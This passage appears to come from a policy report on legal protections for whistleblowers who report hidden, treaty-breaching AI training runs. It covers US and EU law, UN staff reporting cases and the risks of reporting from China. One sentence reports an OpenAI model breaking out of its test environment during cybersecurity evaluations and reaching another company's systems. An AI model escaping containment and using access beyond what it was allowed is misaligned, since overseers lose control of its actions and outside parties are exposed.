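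The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) would protect reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency". This is the bill's most important phrase for cross-border reports, and the bill does not define it. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a "Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency". S.1792 omits "Federal" from its phrase but uses the word when describing which violations an employee may report. A whistleblower who reported to a foreign regulator could argue that the omission was deliberate and that the regulator therefore counts.

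A court would probably read the bill as covering only reports to American bodies. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a gun law's phrase "convicted in any court" meant only American courts. The bill's drafters may have left out "Federal" to include state agencies, although even that is uncertain. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), recommends adding state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients, which would be unnecessary if the current wording clearly covered them.

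Another part of the bill counts against a broad reading. It lets employees report an "AI security vulnerability", defined as a security lapse that could allow someone, "including a foreign entity", to acquire advanced AI technology. A judge might doubt that Congress meant the same law to protect people who give information about that technology to foreign agencies.

Even if a treaty body counted as a regulatory agency, the bill protects only a "lawful act" and creates no immunity from criminal law. If the engineer's report broke the Espionage Act or an export rule, her employer could dismiss her for it and argue that the bill did not apply. The same could happen if she disclosed a trade secret, because the federal immunity for trade secret disclosures does not extend to treaty bodies.

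The bill also does not specify whose law decides whether an act is lawful. Suppose an American company's employee in Shanghai tells the US Justice Department about a forbidden run there. American law might permit the report while Chinese law treats it as a serious crime. The company could argue that the report was unlawful where the employee made it. A court might well reject this argument, since accepting it would let foreign secrecy laws limit an American right, but the employee could not count on that.

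The engineer would also have to show that she reported something the bill covers, such as a "violation of Federal law" related to AI. The Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a non-self-executing treaty is not binding federal law in American courts. Breaching such a treaty would probably not violate federal law on its own. She might still meet the reasonable-belief standard, because an engineer with no legal training could easily assume that a treaty her country had ratified was part of its law.

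The bill also covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger involves no breach of the law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for such a rule with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

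Gitau and colleagues object that the words "failure to appropriately respond" would force a whistleblower to prove both that there was a danger and that the company handled it badly. The company could call almost any response adequate. This would be especially easy for the engineer's employer, which could say that it had told the government about the run and that officials had approved it.

### The European Union

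The EU's Whistleblower Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. On the same day, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

To use this protection, the engineer would need grounds to believe that the hidden run breached the AI Act or another listed EU law. The AI Act does not forbid large training runs, but it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether a worker could report risks from a model that the company uses only internally. A secret model would probably be used only internally.

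The AI Office's whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to AI providers, including contractors and shareholders. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox. The office acknowledges a report within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and normally explains what it has done within three months (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, which is not anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act complaints tool*).

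Koivula and Koch explain that EU protection for someone who uses the tool from California depends on her legal relationship with her employer, not her citizenship. An employee in San Francisco with an Irish contract and one in Dublin with a Californian contract would both be covered if they reported breaches of EU law. An ordinary Californian employee would have no EU protection and would have to rely on section 1102.5, which does not cover breaches of EU law and probably does not cover reports to the Commission.

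If her company had also misled its shareholders, she could report that separately to the SEC. AIWI notes that she would not automatically lose SEC protection by also telling the AI Office.

National security is another gap, because the Directive leaves it to member states. The AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European government described the hidden run as a defence project, the company might have no duties under the AI Act, and the engineer would have no breach to report. EU courts interpret security exceptions strictly, so a government could not simply label an ordinary commercial run a defence project. But the engineer would have to take the risk of reporting before a court decided whether the exemption applied.

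### Asking a protected recipient to forward the report

Since these laws protect reports to domestic or EU offices, the engineer could report to one of those offices and ask it to inform the treaty body. The RAISE Act lets New York's new office send incident reports to "other governmental entities" and does not limit these to American ones. It also lets the office consider trade secrets and national security before sharing a report. The EU's AI Office can pass on information that identifies a whistleblower only if she consents.

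Forwarding would protect the engineer's job better than a direct report, but the office would decide whether to pass the report on. A state attorney general who told foreign inspectors about a secret federal project would face heavy pressure from the federal government, and probably a lawsuit. The AI Office depends less on any one government, so forwarding looks more promising for a European engineer whose national government is hiding a run. It would be useless in a country with no independent office.

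### Proposed reforms

Gitau and colleagues recommend many improvements to S.1792. They want the bill to cover breaches of state AI law and protect outside evaluators who test a company's models. Any punishment within 90 days of a report would be presumed to be retaliation, and companies would face fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. Foreign workers who lost their visas because they reported could stay and work for up to two years, with extensions while their complaint was pending. The visa change would matter a great deal to an engineer who would otherwise have to return to a country that might prosecute her.

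None of these amendments adds a foreign or international recipient. The closest is a proposal to protect public disclosure of unclassified information if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Under that proposal, as under the EU Directive, a whistleblower might be safer going to a newspaper than to the inspectors.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, list only domestic authorities as external recipients. They advise against protecting public disclosure because it would be unprecedented in the United States, although both signed the analysis that recommends such protection. Their guide includes immunity from criminal and civil liability for protected disclosures. S.1792 does not, and without that immunity, an amendment adding a treaty body to the list would do little to help the engineer.

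LawAI's analysis of SB 53 identifies similar gaps, including that the law excludes contractors and does not protect public disclosure, but it does not propose foreign or international recipients for reports either. The omission is understandable because all these groups are trying to improve domestic regulation and no treaty body for AI exists yet. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues for protecting the warning whatever channel the worker uses. That principle would logically extend to warnings given to treaty inspectors.

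In plain words, an American amendment would need to include something like this:

1. A person may report to the inspection body of any AI agreement that the United States has joined, or to a foreign regulator that Congress has named.
2. She may report anything she reasonably believes to be a breach of the agreement, even if no other American law forbids it.
3. She may describe the breach and tell inspectors where the evidence is. She may not hand over model weights, source code or unrelated secrets.
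4. A report within these limits is lawful, whatever secrecy, espionage, trade-secret and export laws would otherwise provide. No contract can forbid it.
5. No employer or official may punish her for it. This applies to everyone who works for an American company or its subsidiaries, in any country.
6. If the United States leaves the agreement, people who have already reported keep their protection.

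The fourth clause is the most important and would be the hardest to pass, because it would let an employee reveal a classified project without the government's permission. Congress would have to enact it, because a state cannot create an exception to the Espionage Act, though California could add a treaty body to its own list of recipients. The fifth clause mentions subsidiaries and other countries because courts would otherwise presume that the law applies only within the United States.

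### The case against

Opponents could reasonably say that such a law would help rivals steal American technology. A treaty body would employ people from competing countries, and under the MIRI draft the Chinese government would see every American report. Even a description of a run can reveal how much computing power a company has and what it is working on. A spy who was caught could also claim to have been reporting a violation.

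The third clause would limit these losses. It would not protect someone caught copying model weights, and a country that joined the treaty would already have agreed to let inspectors see some sensitive information. The objection is much stronger against protecting reports to any foreign government. A foreign regulator may favour its own country's companies and have no duty to keep the information from them. This is a good reason to name foreign regulators individually, and perhaps to name none at first.

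Another concern is forum shopping, which means choosing the authority most likely to give the desired result. If a domestic regulator investigated an employee's complaint and found nothing wrong, she could take it to a stricter regulator abroad, and the company might then face several investigations of the same facts. An employee expecting dismissal for poor work could also look for any recipient to whom a report would make her harder to fire.

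The first problem is smaller with a treaty body because all members would have agreed to the same limits on training runs. Congress could reduce it further by adapting New York's rule on telling the employer first. An insider would have to report to a domestic authority before going to the treaty body, unless she reasonably believed that the authority already knew and would not act, or would conceal the evidence. The engineer would qualify for that exception. The employee expecting dismissal poses the same risk under domestic laws, which address it by letting an employer show that it would have dismissed her anyway.

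Reciprocity is a harder problem. If the United States protected its insiders and China did not, inspectors would probably hear more about American violations than Chinese ones. Congress could delay the amendment until other members had passed equivalent laws, but a government could pass such a law and then ignore it. American legislators would have to decide whether evidence from their own companies was worth giving when they might get little in return.

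## Staff of international organizations who report their own employer

An inspector at a treaty body may need to report wrongdoing by her own employer. A superior might remove a finding to please a powerful member state, or an official might give a whistleblower's name to the government that person reported. National whistleblower laws would do very little to protect an inspector who reported either act.

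### Immunity from national courts

International organizations are usually immune from national courts. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives its immunity. Most other organizations have similar protection under their founding treaties or agreements with the host country. Immunity stops a host government from using its courts to control the organization, but it also prevents a UN employee in New York from suing the UN under the state's whistleblower statute.

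The 1946 convention that gives the UN immunity also obliges it to provide another way of settling disputes. The UN has its own Dispute Tribunal, and either side can appeal to the UN Appeals Tribunal. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons inspectorate go to a tribunal run by the International Labour Organization in Geneva. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an organization's immunity in an employment case largely because the workers had a reasonable alternative of this kind.

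Officials also have personal immunity for what they say and do in their official capacity, but it belongs to the organization, which can waive it. If an inspector's home state prosecuted her for exposing the treaty body she works for, that body could waive her immunity or deny that the disclosure was part of her job.

### The UN policy step by step

The UN's current rules, set out in a 2017 bulletin from the Secretary-General (ST/SGB/2017/2/Rev.1), protect staff, contractors, interns and volunteers who report misconduct in good faith. Misconduct essentially means that UN staff have broken the organization's rules, so a scientific disagreement would not count unless someone had, for example, falsified a result.

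Staff should normally report to a manager, the head of their office or the UN's investigators, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS). The policy protects a report to an outsider only if it meets three conditions, which the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023) sets out:

1. The report is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or a violation of national or international law.
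2. Internal channels are not usable, because the person has grounds to fear retaliation from those she would report to, because someone is likely to hide or destroy evidence, or because she has already reported internally and heard nothing in writing for six months.
3. She accepts no payment or other benefit for the report.

Someone who suffers retaliation can apply to the UN Ethics Office, which decides whether she made a protected report and whether there is a prima facie case that the report contributed to the harm. If it finds both, the Office of Internal Oversight Services investigates. Management must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The Ethics Office reviews the investigators' findings and can recommend remedies to the head of the department and, if the response is unsatisfactory, to the Secretary-General. If the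 Ethics Office turns down an application, the applicant can ask the alternate chair of the Ethics Panel, a group of ethics officers from across the UN, to review the decision.

The UN Dispute Tribunal can cancel a management decision, such as a dismissal, and award compensation, normally up to two years' net base pay. In dismissal cases, the UN can usually pay instead of giving the person their job back.

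The UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) gives these figures:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries about retaliation | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 |
| Preliminary reviews completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 |
| Prima facie cases | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Findings of retaliation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Over the five years, the office completed 223 preliminary reviews, found 39 prima facie cases and confirmed retaliation in 14. Investigations can run into the following year, so the rows do not match exactly. The low success rate could mean that many claims were weak or that the office is too cautious. In 2025 the panel's chair overturned four of ten decisions by ethics offices elsewhere in the UN system, which suggests that some caution is unjustified. The alternate chair, who reviews the main office's own decisions, overturned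 only two and upheld 17.

### Criticism from the UN's own inspectors

*Review of Whistle-blower Policies and Practices in United Nations System Organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018) examined 28 organizations for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's external oversight body. According to the Third World Network, Cronin and Afifi interviewed more than 400 people, including 17 who had reported both wrongdoing and retaliation. Devex's *UN's lack of protection for whistleblowers* explains that the review found protection policies to be inconsistent and of limited practical use, and that staff who saw misconduct were unlikely to report it.

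The Ethics Office has since begun presenting its annual report directly to the General Assembly, which is meant to make it more independent. OIOS has also begun referring people to the office before any retaliation happens. It made 29 such referrals between 2023 and 2025, after none in the previous two years. But the 2017 policy is still in force, and the Ethics Office still relies on management to carry out its recommendations.

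Member states can press international organizations to protect whistleblowers by withholding contributions. Congress passed a law withholding 15% of American funding from organizations that had not adopted good whistleblower protections, but by April 2017 the United States had used it only once, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* (2017).

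### James Wasserstrom in Kosovo

James Wasserstrom headed the office that oversaw publicly owned companies for the UN mission in Kosovo. In 2007 he reported misconduct and cooperated with the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services. He said senior officials retaliated by closing his office, ending his assignment and investigating him. During the investigation, officials took his passport at the border, searched his home and car, and put up posters with his photograph to keep him out of the mission's headquarters.

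In the UN Appeals Tribunal case *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2014), the UN said the mission had decided to close Wasserstrom's office in October 2006, months before his reports, and had good reason to investigate a possible conflict of interest. The Ethics Office at first found a prima facie case of retaliation. The Office of Internal Oversight Services then concluded that some of the measures seemed excessive but were not retaliatory, and the Ethics Office accepted this.

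In 2012 the Dispute Tribunal ruled that the Ethics Office should have questioned inconsistencies in the OIOS report. It later awarded Wasserstrom $50,000 for distress and humiliation, though it found too little evidence that closing his office was retaliation. It also found that the Secretary-General had deliberately disobeyed its orders to disclose documents.

Both sides appealed. In June 2014 the Appeals Tribunal held, with one judge dissenting, that the Ethics Office only makes recommendations, which the tribunals cannot review. It therefore reversed the ruling on liability and set aside the judgment on relief, according to the United Nations' *2014-UNAT-457, Wasserstorm*. Wasserstrom had lost his case seven years after his complaint.

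Staff can still challenge management's actions against them. In June 2025 the Dispute Tribunal ruled that the UN's pension fund had unlawfully removed a senior investment officer in retaliation for protected whistleblowing, according to XUNICEF News and Views (2025). A dismissed inspector would therefore do better to contest the dismissal itself than the Ethics Office's view of it.

### Emma Reilly and the names given to China

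Emma Reilly, a lawyer at the UN human rights office in Geneva, began complaining in 2013 that the office was telling China which Chinese activists planned to attend the Human Rights Council. According to her account in *Emma Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (UN Appeals Tribunal, 2025), China's mission sent the Council's secretariat a list of 12 or 13 names, and the secretariat told the mission which of those people were coming.

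A UN spokesman denied that the office had handed over names, and said that no activist had ever been at risk and that the office had stopped confirming attendance in 2015. Reilly replied that "confirming" was a euphemism, because Beijing did not otherwise know who would attend (both positions are in Scoop's *Whistleblower Rejects UN Denial That It Handed Names Of Dissidents To China*). Even on the UN's account, the office told a government in advance about named people whom that government might want to silence. An activist told the Dispute Tribunal that the authorities had used his brother to pressure him not to testify at the Council, and the UN did not seriously dispute his evidence.

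The two sides also disagree about whether anyone investigated. In 2017 the High Commissioner told Reilly that internal bodies had already reviewed or investigated her allegations. The Dispute Tribunal later found evidence that nobody had ever investigated the name-sharing.

The handling of Reilly's retaliation claims shows how much control management has over the process. In July 2020 an alternate chair of the Ethics Panel found a prima facie case of retaliation and wrote that it had been constant since 2013. A senior management official refused to implement his recommendations. She argued that the complaint before him concerned a different matter, that he had not asked management for its side, and that he had proposed remedies before any investigation. The Ethics Office then recommended an outside investigator because OIOS appeared to have a conflict of interest. The same official sent the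 case to OIOS anyway, which declined to investigate.

A new reviewer found no prima facie case on 30 July 2021. The same day, the UN formally accused Reilly of misconduct for speaking publicly despite instructions not to, and dismissed her that November.

The Dispute Tribunal accepted that the policy did not authorize the official to reject the reviewer's report, but upheld the rejection as reasonable. The UN Appeals Tribunal dismissed Reilly's appeal in June 2025. The objections to the report had some merit, especially that the reviewer had not heard from management. But a protection system is weak if the organization accused of retaliation can reject an independent finding and help arrange a new review.

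The Dispute Tribunal gave a more useful ruling in her dismissal case in 2023. It held that her letters to member states and the European Union met all three conditions for outside disclosure, even though the UN had ordered her not to contact them. It still upheld the dismissal because of her media interviews and more than 300 social media posts, which it called a campaign to vilify the organization.

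If an AI treaty body had the same rules, an inspector who learned that a colleague had passed on the engineer's name could probably tell other member states, but she could lose her job for going to the press. She would not have to wait six months before telling the member states if she had a well-founded fear of retaliation or that evidence would be destroyed.

### The Douma inspectors

On 7 April 2018 an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 40 people, according to first responders. In March 2019 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Syria and its ally Russia accused insurgents of staging the attack.

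Two inspectors disputed the OPCW's work. "Inspector A" wrote an engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found at the scene and thought someone had more likely placed them there by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) recounts that the document appeared on a website in May 2019. "Inspector B" had emailed a senior official in June 2018 to complain that a draft interim report misrepresented the evidence and overstated the case for chlorine. WikiLeaks published the email in November 2019.

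According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2020), Inspector B later wrote to the OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, that he and his colleague had taken a great risk because something had gone wrong inside the organization. Russia alleged in a document circulated at the United Nations (2020) that the OPCW had suppressed information, let a member state interfere, and excluded almost all the experts who went to Douma from drafting the report.

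Arias stood by the report and said that individuals in any thorough inquiry will express subjective views (The New Arab, *In face of whistleblower claims, chemical watchdog defends Syria attack report*). His deputy, Odette Melono, led an inquiry into the leaks with two outside investigators (*Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing*). The inquiry found deliberate and premeditated breaches of confidentiality.

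The OPCW also answered the technical claims, saying that Inspector A had played a minor supporting role, was not a member of the fact-finding team, and had written his assessment without authorization or access to all the evidence. Inspector B had left in August 2018, before the team did most of its analysis. Outside engineering experts consulted by the team had found the damage consistent with cylinders falling from a height. In Arias's view, the two men were not whistleblowers and could not accept that the evidence was against them. In January 2023, a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people.

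The OPCW has the stronger case on what happened in Douma. Internal protest also seems to have had some effect, because the interim report, published two weeks after Inspector B's email, omitted the draft's conclusion that chlorine was the likely cause. But Melono was the organization's second-in-command, and her inquiry was about who had leaked documents, not whether managers had suppressed evidence. An independent review of the inspectors' complaint might have cleared the OPCW more convincingly. Without one, Russia and Syria could keep citing the inspectors to attack the whole investigation.

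### Routes outside the chain of command

An AI treaty body should expect similar disputes, since its findings could lead to sanctions against a major power. There are four main ways to let its inspectors report concerns without going through their superiors.

| Route | If a superior alters a finding | If someone reveals a reporter's name | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ombudsman | Can read the files and tell the members | Can stop further disclosure and warn the reporter at once | Depends on who appoints the ombudsman |
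| Outside tribunal | Can compensate or reinstate the inspector | Can award damages afterwards | Slow, and poorly suited to technical disputes |
| Report to all parties | Makes the finding hard to bury | Tells the accused state too | Turns a technical dispute into a political one |
| Waiver of immunity | Lets the inspector sue in a national court | Could let the reporter sue as well | Governments could use their courts to harass the body |

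An ombudsman is the best place to start, because a reporter whose name has reached her government may have only hours to leave. The European Commission had to pay Stanley Adams damages for not trying to warn him, but only long after his arrest. The treaty could require the ombudsman to warn the reporter immediately and help her reach safety.

To avoid the UN's problems, the member states should appoint the ombudsman for a single fixed term, and the head of the treaty body should not be able to dismiss her or reject her findings. The ombudsman should be able to suspend a dismissal while she investigates. If she turns the inspector down, the inspector should be able to appeal to an outside tribunal, which Wasserstrom could not do.

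When an organization alters its inspectors' findings, reporting to all parties to the treaty works well if the treaty makes it routine. Inspectors who disagreed with a report could attach a signed dissent, as judges do, once the ombudsman had removed anything that might identify a source. A panel of outside experts could then answer the dissent in writing. The accused state might bribe or threaten an inspector into dissenting, but the members would read the dissent and the reply together, instead of seeing only the dissent through a leak to WikiLeaks.

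Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would receive everything. This rule would make it hard for a manager to hide evidence from those two governments, though not from the other members. But it would also expose whistleblowers to both governments.

A waiver of immunity is most useful as a fallback. Heads of organizations rarely want to waive immunity in a case against themselves, so the treaty would have to waive it in advance. The treaty could limit the waiver to claims of retaliation or breach of confidentiality, and to the courts of one country with independent judges. A member state under inspection could not then use its own courts to pressure the inspectors.

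## Reporting from inside authoritarian states that develop advanced AI

An inspectorate with an independent ombudsman still depends on insiders being able to reach it, which will be hardest in authoritarian states. China matters most because it has leading AI developers and a one-party government that controls the courts, the press and the borders. Suppose the engineer works for an AI company in Hangzhou, finds the forbidden run, and learns that officials in Beijing ordered it.

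### Reporting to the Chinese state

The Chinese government pays people who report companies. Under rules published by Shanghai's market regulator, the reward is 5%, 3% or 1% of the fine, depending on the seriousness of the case and the quality of the evidence. Company insiders get double. The maximum is 1 million yuan (about $148,000) per case. The national rules let regulators pay insiders more than the maximum, according to DLA Piper's *Raising the bar on blowing the whistle*, but Shanghai's rules do not.

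Several industries in China have their own whistleblower schemes. In January 2026 the top reward for reporting securities violations rose to 1 million yuan, according to Caixin's *China Raises Whistleblower Rewards for Securities Violations to 1 Million Yuan* (2026). Since May 2025 insiders have also been able to earn rewards for reporting safety problems with drugs and medical devices, the legal site CTILS reports. In *China targets platform-economy risks in Beijing whistleblower revamp*, Li (2026) describes draft rules for food delivery and online shopping platforms.

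Some of these schemes cover more people than American whistleblower laws do. A 2024 draft notice on food companies covers temporary staff, business contacts and people who left within the past year, but they must report under their real names.

China protects whistleblowers from retaliation less consistently than it rewards them. Finance has more pilot programmes offering this protection than most sectors, according to Zhong Lun's *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors*. China's constitution gives citizens the right to report officials who break the law, and under article 254 of the Criminal Law, officials who retaliate can be imprisoned for up to seven years. But the agencies that would enforce these rules answer to the leadership that ordered the training run.

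The market regulators' reward schemes also exclude some whistleblowers. The government of Yunyang County, in Chongqing, refuses rewards to people with a legal duty to supervise or report, and to anyone who obtained the evidence unlawfully, which could include an engineer who copied her company's logs. More fundamentally, these schemes pay only when a Chinese authority confirms that a company broke Chinese law, which it would not do for a run the government had ordered.

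If the company were also deceiving the Chinese government, and that government wanted to keep the treaty, it could add forbidden training runs to the violations it rewards people for reporting.

### Going public or speaking to foreigners

People who go outside these channels take a much greater risk. In December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private online group about a SARS-like illness. Police made him sign a reprimand for making false statements. They withdrew the reprimand in March 2020, after he had died of Covid-19 and a national inquiry had criticized it.

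Contact with foreigners increases the danger to whistleblowers. In April 2015 a Beijing court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years in prison for giving a foreign website an internal Communist Party document that warned against press freedom and other Western ideas. An appeal court cut the sentence to five years and let her serve it outside prison because of her health. Police had also detained her son, and she said she had confessed on state television to protect him. The courts treated a document about ideology as a state secret, so they would almost certainly treat a hidden training run as one too.

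Colleagues also have a financial reason to watch for such contacts. Rules that the Ministry of State Security issued in 2022 set rewards of more than 100,000 yuan for the most valuable tips about threats to national security.

### Passports, exit bans and relatives

China's limits on travel by AI staff began as advice. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* describes a start-up founder who cancelled a US trip on Beijing's instructions.

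By May 2026, some staff doing advanced AI work at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel anywhere abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). China had long restricted academics and managers of state-owned companies in this way, but applying the restrictions to private AI companies was new. *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* (The Next Web) adds that employers were asking top researchers to surrender their passports. That claim is less certain, because Nusca mentions only the travel approvals for private AI staff.

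In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that two executives of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, could not leave China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). In April the Chinese government told the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus.

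A new regulation has given such bans a firmer legal footing since 15 September 2026. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), a translation, shows how it could affect the engineer:

- Officials may stop a citizen from leaving if she has broken export-control or technology-export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit for this ban.
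- If she commits an offence abroad that endangers national security, officials may bar her from leaving again for six months to three years after she returns.
- Immigration officers checking her reasons for travel may demand documents and electronic data.
- Officials must normally give written reasons for a ban and explain how to challenge it, but they need not tell her anything if doing so could affect national security. She might learn of the ban only at the airport.

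China's internet regulator said the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, find no new general requirement for permission to travel. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises on export controls, thinks the rules give a clear legal basis for bans like the one reported at Manus. These readings are compatible, because most Chinese travellers will notice little, while an engineer with knowledge of advanced models is among the people the export clause is most likely to affect. In October, China proposed adding AI technologies to its export-control list, which would give officials more rules to cite against her.

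Travel restrictions now extend to some families. Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). Bloomberg's sources said this was not a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many families are affected. Officials plan to add more people over time.

### Why the usual safeguards fail

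A whistleblower in a democracy can usually hope that a judge will rule against the government. In China, the courts are under Communist Party leadership, and in 2017 the chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. In national security cases, police can hold a suspect for up to six months in a place they choose, and the suspect's lawyer needs police permission to visit.

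Encryption does not solve the communication problem either. Baker and colleagues point out that standard tools like VPNs and Tor, which hides who is talking to whom online, do not protect someone whose computer the government has compromised or whose screen a camera can see.

The chance of a report also depends heavily on how many people know about the violation. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only ten people know, it falls to about 10%, and if fear also cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, it falls to 1%. Hearing nothing from China would therefore give inspectors almost no evidence that no violation had occurred.

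Finally, a person can leave, but her parents may stay. Even a perfect asylum offer protects only the people who can reach it.

### Five ways to reach inspectors

The proposals differ in how much they ask of the government that might be cheating.

| Proposal | What the state must do | How the state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular private meetings | Accept a building it cannot enter and send staff there | Leave people off the list; question staff afterwards |
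| Surveillance-resistant channel | Nothing for an online channel; admit equipment or premises for others | Block the channel, watch its users or run a fake one |
| Anonymous reports | Nothing | Identify the author from the content; send in fakes |
| Protection of relatives | Let families travel and leave them alone | Use unannounced exit bans or informal pressure |
| Reporting after departure | Let staff leave | Refuse permission; keep relatives at home |

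The most developed idea, from Baker and colleagues, is for a state to regularly send many of its AI staff to private meetings in a nearby building that the inspectors physically secure. Everyone stays for the same length of time, including those with nothing to report, so a visit does not mark anyone as an informant. Sending all staff would be impractical at companies such as Amazon's cloud business, which has around 100,000 employees, so the visits would focus on the most relevant people.

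The obvious way for a state to cheat is to leave the secret project's staff off the list or send impostors. Baker and colleagues say that the omitted staff or the impostors could themselves reveal the deception. Inspectors could also make their own lists. One hardware security academic told Baker's team that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in that field, including graduate students. For AI researchers, inspectors could start with the named contributors to published models and ask to see anyone who had suddenly stopped publishing.

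The content of a report is harder to disguise than the visit. Suppose 200 employees visit in one month and one reports the run. If only eight of the 200 knew about it, an inspection of that cluster a week later narrows the suspects to eight. Officials could then give each of the eight a different false detail, such as the date the chips will move, and see which one the inspectors ask about.

Inspectors could hide the link between a tip and an inspection by also choosing sites at random. But with 1,000 clusters and 15 random inspections a year, each cluster would have only a 1.5% chance of a random visit that year, so officials would still suspect a tip. If only 50 data centres were large enough to matter, the chance would be 30%, and an inspection would be much weaker evidence of a tip. Private meetings therefore protect people best when inspectors already visit every important site often.

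The state could also question staff when they came back. A treaty could forbid this, and employees could report breaches at their next visit, but they might be too frightened to do so. If the government refused to hold the meetings, the other members could treat the refusal itself as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspections already work on a similar presumption.

Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will try to cheat, but think whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably work anyway. That seems optimistic for China. The surveillance-resistant channels they want would have to hide both the message and the fact that someone had sent one. An online channel could suit an electrician or supplier whom nobody watches closely, and Baker and colleagues suggest Tor for such people. A researcher on a secret project would take a much bigger risk. She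 would also have to wonder whether the channel was genuine, as the Russian security service's stings show.

The CIA's losses in China suggest how dangerous it could be to report from inside an authoritarian state. In 2017 the New York Times reported that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012. Investigators disagreed about whether a traitor or a compromised communication system was to blame. An AI inspectorate would have far less experience protecting sources than the CIA.

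Anonymous reporting requires no cooperation from the Chinese government, so it is the easiest option to offer. It is most useful for facts that many people know, such as the location of an undeclared building, because the content then does not help identify the author.

A treaty could protect relatives by guaranteeing that the families of AI staff may travel, and by letting members inspect a site if a government stops a family from travelling. The guarantee should cover all these families, because moving one abroad shortly before an inspection would point to the informant. China would have to give up travel controls that it has only recently extended. It could still pressure a family without issuing an order, for example by having an employer dismiss an engineer's brother.

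The safest course for the engineer is usually to say nothing until she has left. She could then talk to inspectors at length, and they could check her identity. But her information might be months old, and new rules have restricted some ways of leaving. Investment rules in force since July 2026 restrict sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Bloomberg argues that ambitious specialists may now have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or go, according to a summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Those who go early will know less about secret projects. Leaving also does not end the danger, since a government can pursue people abroad.

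Leaving the country before reporting is more promising in the United Arab Emirates, an authoritarian state that is building very large data centres. Most workers there are foreigners, whose families often live beyond the government's reach. An engineer who went home to India could report what she had seen with less fear for her parents.

### Would Beijing see spies?

Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a foreign reporting programme was a way to recruit spies. In May 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin that encouraged Chinese officials to contact it. An American-backed hotline for AI engineers would look very similar, especially if it offered money and asylum. The hotline could also give China's security services a pretext for arresting researchers who had never used it.

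The suspicion is harder to sustain if China has agreed to the programme and the same rules apply in California. Agreed limits on what staff may disclose would also help, as would keeping the receiving office separate from national intelligence agencies.

Beijing could also point out that democracies prosecute people who give secrets to foreigners. An American who told Chinese inspectors about a secret military training run could face life imprisonment. The United States has also stopped citizens from travelling. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the government's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's officers abroad.

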